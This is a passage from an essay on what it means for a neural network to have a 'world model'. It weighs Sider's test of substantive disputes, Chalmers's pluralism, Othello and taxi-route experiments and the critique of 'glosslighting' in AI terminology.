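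If these people are arguing about which definition to adopt, one of them might be right. For the philosopher Theodore Sider, that would mean choosing a concept that, in Plato's metaphor, carves reality at its joints, rather than a contrived one. Nelson Goodman's example of a contrived concept is "grue", which applies to green things first observed before a certain date and to blue things not first observed before then. We could describe emeralds with it, but the description would fit them badly.

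*Substantivity in Feminist Metaphysics* (Sider 2017) uses this idea to test whether a question is substantive. The test considers all the meanings a word could have had that fit its role and carve at the joints equally well. If a sentence is true on some of these meanings and false on others, the question it answers is not substantive. "Pluto is a planet" fails the test because astronomers could have chosen a reasonable meaning that included Pluto. "At least one planet orbits the Sun" passes because Jupiter is a planet on every reasonable meaning.

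The Othello network trained on random games is like Jupiter, because it has a world model in the decodable, causal and coherent senses. It arguably has one in the counterfactual sense too, since it produced legal moves for boards that no game can reach. The network trained on tournament games is like Pluto, because it has a world model in the decodable and causal senses but not in the coherent one. If the senses are equally good, there is nothing further to find out about whether the tournament network "really" has a world model.

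The competing definitions may not be equally good. In a reply to critics, Sider argues that if only one candidate meaning carves at the joints, or matches the structure of reality, then a question that uses that meaning is not merely verbal, even when other meanings are available. In *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, Sider (2013) recommends looking for such a meaning by choosing concepts and theories together and keeping the pair that predicts the most data with the simplest and most powerful laws. Physicists have found successful laws using "mass" and "charge", but nobody has found predictive laws using star signs.

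On this view, good concepts can also come from outside physics. Sider discusses Sally Haslanger's view that "gender" and "sex" name different things because theorists need both to explain certain kinds of oppression. If Haslanger is right about the causes, a vocabulary that merged the two would leave out part of how society works, even though people made that part. A concept from computer science could likewise be a good one because explanations need it.

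By this standard, a decodable world model explains the least, since a network can hold information that never affects its output. Coherence and counterfactual competence mostly describe what a system does, which is what a theory needs to explain. A causal world model is an internal state that produces the output, so it is the best candidate for a role in a causal theory.

However, the causal sense is poorly suited to stating simple laws. It is false that networks with a causal world model can recover from unexpected moves, because the tournament network has such a model and can't. Coherence does better. In the taxi and Othello experiments, the networks that reliably distinguished different states also handled detours, and the others soon failed. But this is only a handful of networks, and their training could explain both their coherence and their recovery. Random games and wandering routes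 give a network practice with odd situations, which might improve each separately.

There may also be no sharp boundary between having a world model and lacking one. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* argues that humans have world models only in the way that they have utility functions, which are formulas that rank outcomes by how much someone wants them. People don't consult such a formula, but their messy habits of thought approximate it when things go well. If world models are like that, people have them to some degree, and language models might too. Sider could accept this, since he expects concepts above the level of physics to have vague borders. It would still undermine any argument that language models lack something that people have outright.

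Sider's test excludes arbitrary definitions, such as one on which a network has a world model if it was built before 2025 and a probe can read its state, or if it was built later and can plan. No useful law would use that definition. All four serious senses are better than this one, but none is clearly the best.

### One word, several jobs

Chalmers thinks pluralism should be the default for contested terms in philosophy, and he applies it to some scientific terms too. Several different things deserve the name "gene", for example, and they play different roles. He allows exceptions, such as when one role matters far more than the others or one property fills every role best. He and Sider both care about what a concept can explain, so their views are closer than their terminology makes them seem. The practical question for "world model" is whether people who use the term for different purposes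 need the same thing.

Someone who wants to predict where a system will fail should usually ask about coherence. The shortest-path taxi network had excellent scores on probes and on ordinary trips, but those scores did not predict that one detour would usually ruin its route. Testing for coherence requires only outputs, so customers can do it without seeing inside a commercial model. A customer worried about situations quite unlike the training data also needs to test counterfactual competence.

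Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose something similar in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* for AI agents, which work through long tasks using tools. They define an agent's world model as the record it maintains of its task, its surroundings, its tools and itself. Something belongs to the record if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise a later action. To find weaknesses, they would insert facts that contradict later information, or put errors into what the tools report. Two AI travel agents might each book 80 trips out of 100, but one might fail when a hotel changes a date halfway through and the other when a website returns an error. Upreti and colleagues expect such differences to predict failures in real use, but have left the experiment for later.

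Researchers need a causal world model to steer a network from inside, because editing a state has no effect if the output doesn't depend on it. In the one-layer Othello network, for example, they could read the board but not usefully edit it. Steering doesn't require coherence, as the tournament network shows. Marcus's demand for representations that people can interrogate also requires the causal sense, because an inspector could be reassured by an accurate record while the network's output depends on something else.

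Planning needs counterfactual competence. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ possible plans, about a million, and will carry out only one. A clever search lets it ignore most of the rest, but it still has to predict correctly what would happen under many actions it never takes. Even an accurate map of the present state doesn't provide those predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* therefore asks whether a system's predictions change properly with the proposed action, obey the rules of the domain and hold up over many steps. A planner also needs coherence, or it may value the same situation differently depending on how it imagined getting there.

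The survey's highest level goes beyond all four senses and may need a fifth, because it serves a further purpose. A system at that level revises its model when its predictions keep failing. For example, if a warehouse robot's usual door has been bricked up, trying another route solves today's problem, but the robot will plan badly tomorrow unless it also changes its map.

### What the public hears

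Someone who explains AI to the public can't choose a meaning so freely, because readers already have one. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) introduces the idea by telling readers that they have a model of how the world works in their heads. Marketplace contrasts language models with the way a human learns grammar or the laws of physics. Of the four senses, counterfactual competence is closest to what such readers will have in mind, since people use what they know to work out what would happen if they did something. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "has a world model" because a probe found the locations of some cities will therefore mislead them. Writing that "researchers could read the rough location of cities from the network" is much less likely to do so.

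LaCroix and colleagues think AI researchers routinely cause this kind of misunderstanding. They distinguish ordinary ambiguity from "strategic polysemy", in which a word's several meanings give its users an advantage. They mainly criticize a form of it they call "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical definition. The audience hears the familiar meaning, and when challenged, the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one. For example, "hallucination" suggests a mind that misperceives, but on their account a language model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence of words. Glosslighting doesn't require an intent to deceive, but they still hold researchers responsible because the misunderstanding is predictable and researchers could have coined another word.

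According to LaCroix and colleagues, Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976, when he criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He told them to use a meaningless label such as "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that the part implemented some understanding.

LaCroix and colleagues do not discuss "world model", but the term fits their pattern fairly well. It came from psychology, most readers connect it with their own minds, and Gurnee and Tegmark switched to a narrower phrase after critics objected. The term fits less well when researchers define it at the start and write for specialists, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do.

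But the plain descriptions that LaCroix and colleagues offer instead are not neutral, and a reader who adopted them would take a side before seeing any results. They would replace "knowledge" with "Statistical association or memorised text", which builds the parrot position into the glossary. Under "introspection", they state that a model asked about its internal states does not access them. This is an empirical claim, and researchers they cite elsewhere report evidence against it.

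"Stochastic parrot" has the same problem. Bender and her colleagues defined the phrase in a way that doesn't involve playing back the training text, but parrots are known for repeating what they hear, so listeners take it to mean that the model does the same. When shown a sentence the model didn't copy, a defender of the phrase can retreat to the definition. By LaCroix and colleagues' standard, it doesn't matter whether anyone intended this.

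The paper is mostly about words that help companies exaggerate what their systems can do. The word "parrot" understates it, and underestimating a system can also harm people. A security officer who takes the word literally might assume that a model can only repeat attacks somebody has already published.

### What a better word can't settle

None of these reasons for choosing a word is evidence about a network. Suppose a standards committee decides, to protect the public, that only systems with counterfactual competence can be described as having a world model. The tournament network might lose the label, but it would work the same way, and Marcus and Davis would learn nothing about whether Llama-2 uses its map to work out distances.

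Philosophers have raised related objections to Plunkett and Sundell. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two officials might agree on which acts to call "torture" and still disagree about whether any of them is ever permissible. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes are negotiations over words. But Plunkett and Sundell say that speakers argue for the best use of a word on the basis of the social role it already has, and Rast thinks this gets the justification backwards.

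It is easy to make the same mistake with "understand". People tend to trust advice more when they think the adviser understands the subject, so a company has a motive to say that its chatbot understands, and a critic has a motive to deny it. But the word's effect on trust is no evidence that the chatbot deserves it, and someone has to test the advice to find out.

A definition adopted for good reasons can also lead people to false conclusions if they forget that they chose it. An engineer who has learned to say that language models have no world model, because they fail some planning test, may conclude that they have no internal state worth looking for, even though researchers have already found and edited one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
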